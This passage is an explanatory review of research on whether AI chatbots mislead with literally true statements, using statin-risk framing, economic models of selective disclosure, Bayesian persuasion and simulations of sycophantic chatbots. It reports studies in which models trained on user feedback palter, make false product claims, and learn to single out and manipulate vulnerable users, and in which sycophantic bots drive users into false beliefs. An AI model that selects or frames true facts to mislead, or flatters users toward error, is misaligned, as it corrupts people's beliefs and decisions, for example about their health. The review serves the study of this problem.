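# Listener models, personalization and misleading true statements from AI

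## What the claim says and what would have to be true for it to hold

A misleading true statement is a literally true statement, or set of statements, that leads the listener to a false or less accurate belief. Advertisers, lawyers and politicians have long used them. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce them, and whether models that better predict what a particular listener will infer are more effective at misleading that listener.

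Tests of language models mostly check for falsehoods. But a system that made only true statements could still mislead, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, by picking facts that favor one side or by inviting inferences the facts don't support. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, of deception by language models. All of them tested for fabrication, and 18% tested for omission. Only three touched on true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication, and none focused on them.

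### One medicine, two listeners

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol, and large trials have measured their effects closely. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) pooled 19 double-blind trials comparing statins with a placebo. Over about four years, 27.1% of people on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of people on the placebo. Statins reduce heart attacks and strokes by about a quarter for every 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL ("bad") cholesterol. Among people with no history of vascular disease, that means roughly 25 major vascular events avoided for every 1,000 who take the drug for five years. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 other side effects named on statin labels and found trial support for only four. The 66 did not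 include muscle symptoms or new diagnoses of diabetes, because earlier work had already established that statins somewhat increase both.

A woman at raised risk of a heart attack, for example, is afraid of side effects. A speaker tells her that in trials with more than 120,000 patients, over a quarter of those on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness. She concludes that the drug causes muscle pain in one person in four, and she declines it. The speaker said nothing false but withheld the figure for patients on a placebo.

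A man at low risk of a heart attack or stroke dreads having a heart attack, and his blood sugar is close to the threshold for diabetes. The speaker tells him that statins can cut heart attacks and strokes by a quarter and that trials found no support for 62 of 66 suspected side effects, but doesn't mention that statins can raise the risk of diabetes. He starts the drug, believing that it will prevent a heart attack or stroke in 25 of every 100 people like him and that it has almost no drawbacks. If his chance of a heart attack or stroke over five years is 4%, cutting it by a quarter lowers it to 3%, which is a benefit for 1 in 100 people like him.

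If the speaker had swapped the two messages, the man might not have been bothered by muscle pain, and the woman might have kept worrying about it. This guess illustrates the claim that the speaker did better by knowing what each person feared.

### Terms

*Paltering* is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses a false statement, and lying by omission, which is passive, as when a seller lets a buyer's mistake stand. In one of their experiments, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Of the participants who could either admit the problem or lie, 55% lied. Of those who could either admit the problem or say that the car drove smoothly and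 had started without trouble last week at minus 5 degrees Fahrenheit, 71% chose to palter, although the rules of the experiment gave this a lower chance of a sale than lying. Paltering appealed to people partly because it felt more ethical than lying, but those who discovered they had been deceived this way judged it about as harshly.

The same researchers asked 184 executives on a negotiation course about their own habits, and 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, compared with 21% for outright lies. This figure calls for some care because one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations, which she denies, of falsified data in other work. After those allegations, the Many Co-Authors project began recording where the data came from in papers written with her. In the project's *Living #49*, three of the four co-authors state that Gino took part in collecting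 data for the executive survey but for none of the other studies in the paper, so the used-car result is more reliable. Neither number is much of a guide to how often a machine will palter, since people palter partly to protect their self-image.

Paltering requires an intention, and whether language models have intentions is disputed. Shi and colleagues avoid this question by defining deception by its effect, as outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs. "Misleading true statement" likewise describes an effect on the listener, while "paltering" fits only where the aim is known, for instance because an experimenter wrote it into the model's instructions.

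*Selective disclosure* means revealing some true information and withholding the rest in order to influence the listener. How well it works depends on whether the listener allows for what may have been withheld. A *naive listener* treats each true statement as if nobody had selected it to influence them, while a *wary listener* knows that statements may be selected and adjusts for it. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models this difference with a product that has two attributes, of which the seller can show only one. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 to the buyer, and the seller shows the better one, worth 0.8. A naive buyer assumes that the hidden attribute is average and values the product at 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A wary buyer infers that the hidden attribute is worth less than 0.8, so 0.4 on average,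 and values the product at 1.2. If the woman in the statin case had been wary, she would have asked how many people on the placebo had muscle pain.

A *listener model* is whatever a speaker uses to predict how a particular listener will interpret a statement and change their beliefs or choices in response. It may be a written profile, a guess formed during the conversation, or an unwritten pattern that a language model learned in training. *Personalization* is changing the content or form of a message based on information about the individual recipient. A message can be personalized without a listener model. For example, adding the recipient's name to the start of a message requires no prediction of what they will infer.

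### The full-information benchmark

Leaving facts out is not in itself misleading. A doctor who prescribes a statin to someone they have treated for ten years may not explain how the drug works, because the patient already knows. The doctor has modeled the listener and disclosed selectively, and the patient is no worse informed.

To distinguish this doctor from the speaker in the statin case, we have to compare what each listener believes or chooses with the *full-information benchmark*, which is what that listener would believe or choose if given all the relevant facts the speaker has. A selection of facts misleads if it moves the listener away from this benchmark and informs if it moves the listener closer. The woman who feared side effects moved away from it, because she would have put the added risk of muscle symptoms at about 1% if she had known the placebo figure.

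In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game whose rules specify the benchmark, which is the choice the listener would make with all the facts. A persuader wants a listener to pick one of three proposals, say A. The listener lacks some of the facts and initially prefers C, but would pick B if fully informed. The persuader may withhold information but may not state anything false, and so can win only by getting the listener to choose a proposal that the fully informed listener would reject.

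Persuading, tailoring and misleading are different things. Persuasion changes a belief or a choice, in either direction. A chatbot that uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory has persuaded them without misleading them. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model told to stick to accurate claims could also raise belief in such theories. Tailoring fits a message to its recipient, and medicine depends on it. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* recommends that clinicians find out how much each benefit matters to the patient. Tailoring can have accurate belief as its goal. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* describes an online guide that showed each woman her own five-year risk of the disease, with side-effect rates adjusted for her age and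 race. The researchers then tested whether women knew which outcomes the drugs made more or less likely.

The benchmark is hard to define. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and Shi and colleagues say omission is hard to test because the tester must specify what the model should have said. The benchmark also differs from person to person, because two people who know everything about statins can still weigh a sore leg against a small chance of a stroke differently. Nobody can take in every fact, and every speaker has to select when space is short, so the fairer comparison is then with the most informative selection of the same length. An experimenter can settle all of this by design in a game with a dozen facts. It is much harder to settle for a question about immigration or the economy, and most studies of political persuasion measure only how much people's views changed.

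### Five links

The claim that a better listener model helps an AI mislead more effectively is a chain of five smaller claims, and evidence can support or undermine each one separately.

1. Listeners differ in what they infer from the same fact. They come with different fears, values and prior knowledge, and some are warier than others. If everyone drew the same inference, one selection of facts would work best on everybody, and knowledge of the individual would add nothing.

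2. Knowing the difference helps a speaker who may only say true things. This could fail even if listeners differ a great deal. There may be no true facts that point the wrong way, or a generic message may already do nearly as well as a tailored one. A wary listener may also discount whatever the speaker shows. Hoffmann and colleagues even find conditions under which selection leaves a wary listener better informed than a random choice of facts would.

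3. Models have this knowledge or can obtain it. A system might receive a profile, work things out from what the user has written, or simply ask. Success with a profile does not show that a model would gather the same information unprompted, and Moore and colleagues test the two situations separately.

4. Models use the knowledge to choose what to say. A model may be able to describe a user accurately and still give everyone the same answer. Nor does success at persuasion prove that a listener model did the work. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 did poorly when it had to find out a target's beliefs and wishes under controlled conditions, yet it was highly effective at persuading human targets.

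5. The result is less accurate belief, and not merely more agreement. A study that reports a shift of five percentage points toward the position a model argued for has measured agreement. Whether accuracy fell depends on where the listener stood in relation to the benchmark.

The claim is also that a model misleads more when it has more information about the listener. The cleanest test would keep the facts, the aim and the model fixed, vary only what the model can learn about the listener, and measure the listener's beliefs against the benchmark. Few experiments do all of this. A break in the chain would not make models harmless, because a model that has no information about its listener can still select facts that mislead most people.

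### Choice, order and emphasis

The statin case was mainly about which facts the speaker chose. A speaker can also disclose everything and mislead by order, for instance by opening with rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle that affects two or three people in every 100,000 each year, and coming to heart attacks only after the listener has stopped listening. Emphasis can mislead too, because a frightened listener will hear two correct descriptions of the same risk very differently. In the trials that Reith and colleagues pooled for their study of product labels, one kind of abnormal liver test could be described as 41% more common on a statin, or as affecting 0.30% of patients a year on a statin against 0.22% without one.

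There is experimental evidence that this kind of emphasis matters. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, interviewed 952 adults in Michigan by telephone about an imaginary drug that prevents a bone disease but raises the risk of breast cancer. Willingness to recommend the drug to a friend fell further when the interviewer gave the added risk in relative terms. This result is an average over all respondents, so it doesn't show whether a speaker would gain by choosing the form to suit each person.

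Most experiments relevant to the claim test the choice of facts. An experimenter can record which facts a speaker disclosed and work out what a listener who also had the rest would have done. Order and emphasis are harder to score because a listener may have every fact and still be misled. Measuring their effect requires a neutral presentation for comparison, and people may not agree on what is neutral. Results on the choice of facts may therefore understate what a speaker could do by also using order and emphasis.

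### Where the aim comes from

A speaker selects facts to serve a goal, and a language model can acquire a goal in two ways. The simpler way is by instruction, as when a company that runs a chatbot tells it to favor a client's product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced such sponsored recommendations in twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the effect in all twelve, though the paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that such a request does not resolve. Advertising in assistants has made this a practical concern. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should not influence a model's ordinary answers, but users can fail to recognize sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's responses.

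Training can also give a model an aim that nobody asked for. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings, which rewards answers that people like. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models before and after tuning for user satisfaction and found that paltering became more frequent and more harmful. Its example of paltering is a model that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. Much of the measured effect, however, came from outright false claims. In a simulated shop, one model claimed that a product had a feature it lacked in 12% of cases before tuning and 68% after. Another AI model labelled the answers for paltering, and human raters agreed poorly with one another about what counted.

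*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) comes closer to a listener model that emerges from training. Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. The models weren't restricted to true statements, so the result is evidence about whether training can teach a model to tell listeners apart, but much weaker evidence about what a truthful speaker gains from doing so.

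A client's aim pushes everyone toward the client's product, and an investigator can look for it in the model's instructions. The aim of pleasing the user can push different users toward different beliefs. A model with that aim could give the woman who dreads side effects the figure on muscle pain, and the man who dreads a heart attack the figure on prevention, because that is what each is ready to hear.

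## Formal models of a speaker who knows the listener

Knowing what each listener fears or wants helps a truthful speaker only if it changes which facts are best to show. Economists studied this question before chatbots were widely used. Hoffmann and colleagues had online advertising and election campaigns in mind. In one of their examples, a ski resort's Facebook advertisements show family activities to married parents and snowboarding and parties to younger people, and both advertisements can be entirely accurate.

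### One attribute out of two

In their model, as in the earlier example with naive and wary buyers, the sender can show only one of an offer's two attributes because space and attention are limited. One attribute is worth u1 to the receiver and the other u2, so the whole offer is worth u1 + u2. The receiver correctly sees what the attribute shown is worth to her, and she accepts if she expects the whole offer to be worth at least as much as her best alternative.

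The sender knows the product, and the receiver knows her own tastes. If the product is a car with a large trunk and a fast engine, a sender with no information about the receiver cannot tell which feature she would value more, so the choice of which to show is effectively random. A sender with a perfect listener model knows how much she values each feature, u1 and u2, and shows the one she values more.

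A naive receiver assumes that the hidden attribute is average, which is the right guess if the sender chose at random. A wary receiver knows that the sender shows the better attribute, so she assumes that the hidden one equals the average of all possible values below the one she sees. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a naive receiver who sees an attribute worth x values the offer at x + 0.5. A wary receiver values it at x + x/2, or 1.5x.

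Suppose her best alternative is worth 1.2. In the full-information benchmark, she accepts whenever u1 + u2 is at least 1.2, which happens 32% of the time.

When the sender chooses at random, the receiver accepts if the attribute she sees is worth at least 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. Some of these acceptances are mistakes because the hidden attribute is worth too little. If she sees 0.7, the hidden attribute must be worth at least 0.5, and it falls short half the time. If she sees 1, it must be worth at least 0.2, and it falls short a fifth of the time. On average it falls short in 35% of acceptances, so she wrongly accepts 10.5% of all offers.

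When the sender shows a naive receiver the better attribute, she still accepts if it is at least 0.7, so one attribute at that level is now enough. Both fall below it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so she accepts 51% of offers. Her wrong acceptances double to 21%, because when an offer has one good attribute and one poor one, the sender now always shows her the good one.

A wary receiver accepts only if 1.5x is at least 1.2, so the attribute must be worth at least 0.8. She accepts 36% of offers, and 12% of all offers are wrong acceptances. The last two columns of the table add the good offers that each receiver turns down.

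| What the sender shows | Accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random attribute | 30% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 23% |
| The better attribute, to a naive receiver | 51% | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| The better attribute, to a wary receiver | 36% | 12% | 8% | 20% |

The naive receiver makes as many bad decisions as before, but nearly all of them now favor the sender. Her acceptance rate rises by 21 percentage points, a change that a count of bad decisions would miss. Her errors in estimating the offer's worth are typically the same size as before, but she used to guess too high and too low equally often, and she now overestimates by about 0.17 on average.

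The wary receiver does better than she would if the sender knew nothing about her. She learns the value of one attribute directly and an upper limit on the other. A random choice of attribute would have told her nothing about the one she didn't see.

### What a better listener model adds

Hoffmann and colleagues compare a sender who knows nothing about the receiver with one who knows everything, but the same arithmetic covers the cases in between. Suppose the sender's listener model identifies the better attribute with probability p. A naive receiver accepts 51% of the time when she sees the better attribute and 9% of the time when she sees the worse one, so her overall acceptance rate is 9% plus 42% times p. That is 30% when the sender is guessing (p = 0.5), 40.5% when the sender is right three times in four, and 51% when the sender is always right. Wrong acceptances also rise, at 21% times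 p, while her total errors stay at 23%. In this example, then, a better listener model makes a truthful speaker more misleading to naive receivers, in the sense that they make more mistakes in the sender's favor.

How much this knowledge helps the sender depends on how well the sender could do without it, and an uninformed sender may do better than choosing an attribute at random. Suppose 80% of receivers prefer the same attribute. A sender who shows everyone that attribute is right 80% of the time and wins 42.6% acceptance without any personal data. Perfect knowledge of each receiver would add only 8.4 percentage points. If all receivers ranked the two attributes the same way, it would add nothing. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their basic model also covers this case, as when a seller picks the better of two product-test results.

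An experiment could therefore find that personalized messages have only a small advantage either because the system is bad at modeling its listeners or because the listeners are so alike that the generic message already contains the right facts.

### When the listener loses

When values from 0 to 1 are all equally likely, the naive receiver's gains and losses from selection cancel exactly, but this is a special case. Hoffmann and colleagues show that with a symmetrical distribution that peaks in the middle, the result depends on her alternative to the offer. The extra acceptances that selection brings help her on average if she would have refused the offer without any information, but hurt her on average if she would have accepted it anyway.

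Wary buyers gain from selection across a broad class of distributions as long as everyone pays the same price. They can lose when sellers also set a personal price for each buyer and there is little competition. A single seller takes all the extra value, so a wary buyer neither gains nor loses. With two sellers she is worse off, because selection makes the products look more different to her and the seller she chooses can charge more. With enough sellers she gains again.

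A naive buyer who faces a single seller with personal prices fares worst. Suppose she sees an attribute worth 0.9 and her alternative is still worth 1.2. She values the offer at 1.4, so the seller charges her the difference, 0.2. Such an offer is worth only 1.35 on average, which leaves her with 1.15 after paying, 0.05 less than the alternative would have given her.

Competition can protect even an unwary buyer. If two similar sellers show her attributes worth 0.8 and 0.7, she overrates both offers but still picks the one a wary buyer would pick. With personal prices, she pays 0.1 while a wary buyer pays 0.15, because the wary buyer marks down the weaker offer by more and so sees a wider gap between the two. This protection depends on the sellers being evenly matched. If only one seller has the data to select which attributes to show her, she overrates that seller's offer more than the others.

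Hoffmann and colleagues conclude from these results that a ban on collecting personal data helps receivers when competition is weak or uneven, when receivers are unwary and when firms can personalize prices, but hurts them when competition is strong. They extend the argument to two evenly matched candidates who send private messages to voters. Their analysis concerns the receiver's average payoff, however, and a receiver can neither gain nor lose on average while holding inflated beliefs about every offer she sees.

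### Why senders select in secret

Selection can lose the sender business once receivers are wary of it. Suppose the receiver's alternative is worth only 0.6. If she trusts the sender to choose at random, she accepts when she sees at least 0.1, which happens 90% of the time. If she knows that the sender selects, she accepts only when she sees at least 0.4, which happens 84% of the time. The sender would prefer to be one who doesn't select, so one might expect it to give up selection.

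But the receiver cannot see whether the sender has looked at her data. While she trusts the sender, secret selection raises acceptance from 90% to 99%. Once she suspects selection, acceptance would be only 60% if the sender went back to choosing at random, because she would discount every attribute as if the sender had picked it as the better one. Selecting raises acceptance whatever she believes, so the sender selects, she infers this, and acceptance settles at 84%.

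A rule requiring consent changes this, since a sender who never asks for it shows that they haven't looked. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that such a rule can backfire on wary receivers by letting firms commit to the less informative random choice. Naive receivers raise the opposite worry, because nothing they do gives a sender a reason to stop looking.

### Starting beliefs

The result in the ski-resort case depended on the listener's tastes. Listeners can also differ in what they already believe, and the leading model of how this affects a sender's best choice is Bayesian persuasion. "Bayesian" means that the listener updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

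The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must report its full result. The judge would always acquit without an investigation, and would convict 30 defendants in 100 if the investigation were perfect.

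Out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% and convicts. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

Her errors follow the same pattern as the naive buyer's. With no investigation she wrongly acquits 30 people, and with this one she wrongly convicts 30. The number of errors is the same, but they all now favor the prosecutor, even though she is as wary as a person can be. Wariness keeps her from believing too much on average, but it can't give her information that the prosecutor chose not to produce.

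The best investigation depends on how likely the judge thinks guilt is at the start. If she begins at 10%, the same incriminating result raises her belief only to about 21%, and she acquits everyone. The prosecutor can win convictions from her only with a stricter investigation that incriminates no more than one innocent defendant in nine. If she begins at 60%, she convicts without any evidence, so the prosecutor should not investigate. A prosecutor who misjudges her starting belief can end up with no convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by assuming that both sides start from the same belief and know it.

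Researchers have put language models in the sender's role. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models play the game in ordinary prose, in settings such as recommendation letters, courtroom arguments and law enforcement, and reproduced the standard theoretical results. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims drawn from debate collections. Stronger models were more persuasive, and a small model trained by rewarding successful persuasion performed comparably to large ones. The receivers in both studies were also language models, so the results show that a model can learn to play the sender but don't show how people would respond.

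The prosecutor also has to report every result, which few persuaders have to do. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one public test and may then run more in private and publish only the helpful results. Its example is a drug company that registers some trials in advance and hides or delays the findings of later ones. If the receiver knows how many extra tests the sender could have run, her suspicion doesn't hurt the sender, who can prove that nothing is missing by publishing that many results. If the receiver is uncertain enough about the number, and the sender would gain by publishing selectively, the sender ends up worse off than one who could promise to report everything. Someone who asks a language model a question is usually in the uncertain receiver's position, because they can't tell how many relevant facts it left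 out.

### Choosing among true sentences

A speaker can also keep the facts fixed and vary the words. Cognitive scientists study this with the rational speech act model, in which a speaker chooses a sentence by predicting how a listener will interpret it. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds the model in three layers. Here s is a state of the world, m is a message, P(s) is how likely the listener thought s was before hearing m, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

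- A literal listener rules out every state in which the message is false: L0(s | m) ∝ P(s) if m is true in s, and 0 if not.
- A speaker prefers messages that would lead the literal listener to the true state: S1(m | s) ∝ L0(s | m)^α. The larger α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best message. (The full version also subtracts a cost for long or awkward messages.)
- A listener who reasons about the speaker asks in which states this speaker would have chosen this message: L1(s | m) ∝ P(s) × S1(m | s).

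A seller who knows that every apartment in a building has had a leak could truthfully tell two buyers that some of them have. Suppose each buyer initially thought it equally likely that none, some but not all, or all of the apartments had leaked. Taken literally, the sentence rules out "none" and leaves the other two at 50% each.

One buyer assumes that the seller has seen all the repair records. With α set to 1, a helpful seller who knew that every apartment had leaked would say "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time. If only part of the building had leaked, the seller would know this and always say "some". After hearing "some", this buyer puts the chance that all the apartments leaked at 25%.

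The other buyer thinks the seller has looked at only a few apartments. Such a seller would say "some" in either case, so this buyer learns nothing from the word and stays at 50%. A seller who anticipates this can add, truthfully, that they have checked the records for every apartment. That brings the second buyer down to 25%, which the first buyer reached without the added sentence.

Experiments on language support the main steps. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* explains why "some" suggests "not all" only if the listener thinks the speaker is informed. Listeners can draw this inference even when it conflicts with strong prior knowledge. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read that John threw 15 marbles into a pool and that Kevin, who was watching, said that some of them sank. Participants inferred that not all of the marbles had sunk, even though marbles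 normally sink. The inference doesn't require goodwill either. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* points to courtroom examinations, where people draw such inferences from opponents who have strong reasons to mislead them.

### Why wariness helps

The seller in this example profits when the buyer expects a cooperative speaker. According to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), the assumption that speakers cooperate is the standard model's most limiting simplification. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, drop this assumption by giving the speaker two aims. Their speaker scores each message by how well it conveys the truth, plus β times how strongly it supports the conclusion the speaker wants. When β is zero, the speaker is fully cooperative. A listener who suspects that β is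 large discounts what she hears. If the informed buyer decides that the seller would say "some" however many apartments had leaked, her estimate returns from 25% to 50%, so the wording no longer misleads her, though she still doesn't know the truth.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with a game that allows only true evidence. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge has to decide whether their average length is above or below five inches. A contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" can see all the sticks and must reveal one. If the contestant reveals a six-inch stick, a naive judge should lean slightly toward "longer", but a wary judge should reason that it was the contestant's longest stick and lean toward "shorter".

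Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Weak evidence backfired with this group, leaving them at 34.7 on average on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favored the contestant. The remaining 33% stayed at 50.1. The sample therefore included both kinds of listener in the formal models, and the same true fact affected them differently. However, the game made it easy to be wary. Participants knew what each contestant stood to gain, and they had to predict the contestants' choices before judging any evidence, which may have made them think about selection. People may be much less suspicious of a chatbot they take to be neutral.

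Wariness works in both the stick game and the two-attribute model because a listener who knows how the speaker chooses what to say can consider which states of the world would have led to that choice. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) extends this reasoning to speakers who lie, provided the listener knows what limits their lying. She can then rule out every state in which the speaker could not have made the statement, and can sometimes plan her questions to get close to the truth.

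A speaker can also model how wary a listener is. Barnett and colleagues mention that when listeners are unsure about a speaker's agenda, the speaker may do best to hold back the strongest argument to seem neutral. A system that could tell wary users from naive ones might give naive users its most one-sided fact and wary users a more moderate one.

### What the models assume

The senders in the two-attribute model, the courtroom and the stick game all have to tell the truth, so these models fit speakers who don't lie because of rules, training or fear of fact-checkers. Persuaders who are free to lie seldom rely on misleading truths alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which persuaders used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%.

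They also assume that the speaker's listener model is accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues' informed sender knows exactly what each attribute is worth to the receiver, and the prosecutor knows the judge's starting belief. A real system has to estimate these things from a profile or a few messages. In the two-attribute example, the sender's influence falls gradually as its accuracy falls, but the prosecutor loses every case if he expects the judge to start at 30% and the judge actually starts at 10%. The accuracy a system needs will therefore depend on whether it is trying to shift a belief a little or to move it past the threshold for a decision.

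Each sender has one fixed aim, such as a sale or a conviction, that doesn't depend on what is true. In the rational speech act model, a speaker who aims to inform uses the same predictions about the listener to bring her closer to the truth, as a doctor does by skipping what a patient already knows. Scontras and colleagues also describe speakers who weigh informing the listener against making her feel good, and who call a friend's ugly haircut "interesting". A chatbot trained on user ratings may be closer to this kind of speaker than to the prosecutor. Better knowledge of the user would then help it both to inform and to flatter, and the balance would depend on how much weight its training gave each.

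Finally, the two-attribute model depends on limited attention. If the sender could show everything, a wary receiver would treat any silence as bad news. Senders with good attributes would reveal them to avoid suspicion, those with middling ones would then have to follow, and eventually hardly anything would stay hidden, a process economists call unraveling. Hoffmann and colleagues prevent this by allowing the sender to show only one attribute, which suits an advertisement better than a conversation. In a conversation, unlike in their model, the receiver can ask about the other attribute, and a truthful sender then has to reveal it, refuse or change the subject.

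## Simulated conversations with a chatbot that states only facts

In a conversation, a listener can ask about whatever is missing, but the speaker can also learn what she believes and choose the next fact to match. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate what they say, to explain why some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. One version of their simulated bot states only facts.

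### One round

The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and she starts out thinking each answer is 50% likely. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices a view. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view in 70% of rounds and the opposite view in the rest.
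2. The bot privately draws two facts, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot reports one of the two. An impartial bot picks at random, while a sycophantic bot picks the fact that most raises the user's belief in the view she just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. They varied the sycophancy rate, the share of replies that are sycophantic rather than impartial, from 0 to 100%. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer.

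Suppose she says vaccines are dangerous. A random fact would support her 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot has no supporting fact to offer only when both facts point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears a supporting fact 64% of the time. If she is naive, she treats that fact as a random draw. Such a fact is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5 and raises her belief from 50% to 60%. A second one raises it to 69%, and each opposing fact cancels a supporting one. Her belief passes 99% once the supporting facts outnumber the opposing ones by 12.

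If she had said that vaccines are safe, the bot would have given her a fact suggesting danger only 16% of the time. When her belief is at 50%, she is equally likely to voice either view, so the average chance of such a fact is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. Selection changes the mix of facts only once her belief has moved. After three net confirmations, her belief in the false view is at 77%, and she voices it so often that the next fact will probably support it too. The bot pushes other users toward the truth in the same way if their first few facts happen to support it.

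With these settings, a naive user whose factual bot is always sycophantic reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood in about 15% of conversations, compared with under 1% if the bot is impartial. Most of the others come to believe the truth. Someone who saw both facts in every round would nearly always believe the truth, so the 15% depart from this full-information benchmark even though everything they heard was true.

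### Four combinations of user and bot

Chandra and colleagues compared this factual bot with a fabricating one, which can invent a fact when the real ones don't support the user. They also compared the naive user with an informed one, who knows the bot may be sycophantic and how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies. The informed user estimates the bot's sycophancy rate as the conversation goes on.

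| User | Bot | Spirals into the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Rise with the sycophancy rate, to 50% when every reply is sycophantic |
| Naive | Factual | Fewer, but above the impartial bot's level even at a sycophancy rate of 10% |
| Informed | Fabricating | Far fewer; above the impartial level at rates of 10% to 50%, and declining from 60% |
| Informed | Factual | Far fewer than for naive users, but rising with the rate, and more than with the fabricating bot |

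The last row shows, surprisingly, that a bot that tells only the truth misleads an informed user more often than one that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than fabricating them. A fabricating bot can support the user every time, which soon looks suspicious. A factual bot has to contradict her whenever both facts go against her, so it looks more like an impartial bot.

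Another likely reason is that the factual bot's statements remain informative even when the user knows that it selects them to please her. A user who realizes that a bot will invent anything to please her stops updating and stays near 50%, so she can't become 99% confident of anything. With the factual bot, if she says that vaccines are dangerous and hears a supporting fact, she should move from 50% to 57% confidence instead of 60%. An opposing fact should move her further, to 69% confidence that they are safe, because the bot presents one only when it has no supporting fact. She usually learns the truth this way, but an unlucky run of facts can still mislead her.

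Spirals are rare for informed users with either bot. Chandra and colleagues plot their rates on a scale that stops at about 1.5%, while the scale for naive users goes up to 60%. Probability theory limits the rate for informed users to about 1%. If a listener understands the speaker correctly, her odds on the false answer stay the same on average, so odds that start at 1 to 1 can reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion could mislead a fully informed judge much more often because the judge convicted at only 50% confidence. Chandra and colleagues note that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

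### What the bot needs to know

The simulated bot has exact information about the user's beliefs but hardly uses it. All the facts are equally strong, so the bot needs only the side the user has just taken, which she has told it.

Chandra and colleagues simulate only bots that read the user's view correctly, but their model also has implications for bots that misread it. A factual bot that guessed her view at random and chose facts to fit the guess would supply the same mix of facts as an impartial one. If it guessed correctly three times in four, it would have the same effect on a naive user as a bot that always read her correctly but was sycophantic in only half its replies. Given enough rounds, about 6% of naive users would spiral with either bot, compared with about 15% when the bot is always sycophantic and never misreads them. In this model, a more accurate listener model therefore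 makes a truthful, approval-seeking bot more misleading.

Whether the bot needs a listener model depends on its aim. The simulated bot has no conclusion to push and only validates what the user says in each round, so any false belief the user ends up with is a by-product. A bot designed to convince everyone that vaccines are dangerous would report a fact suggesting danger whenever it had one, 64% of the time, whatever the user said. More than nine in ten naive users would spiral within 100 rounds, even without a listener model. Knowing the user's view wouldn't help this bot, because every user starts with the same belief and interprets each fact in the same way. To test whether listener models help a speaker with a fixed aim, a simulation would need users who differ in their starting beliefs or in how they interpret facts.

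### Extensions of the simulation

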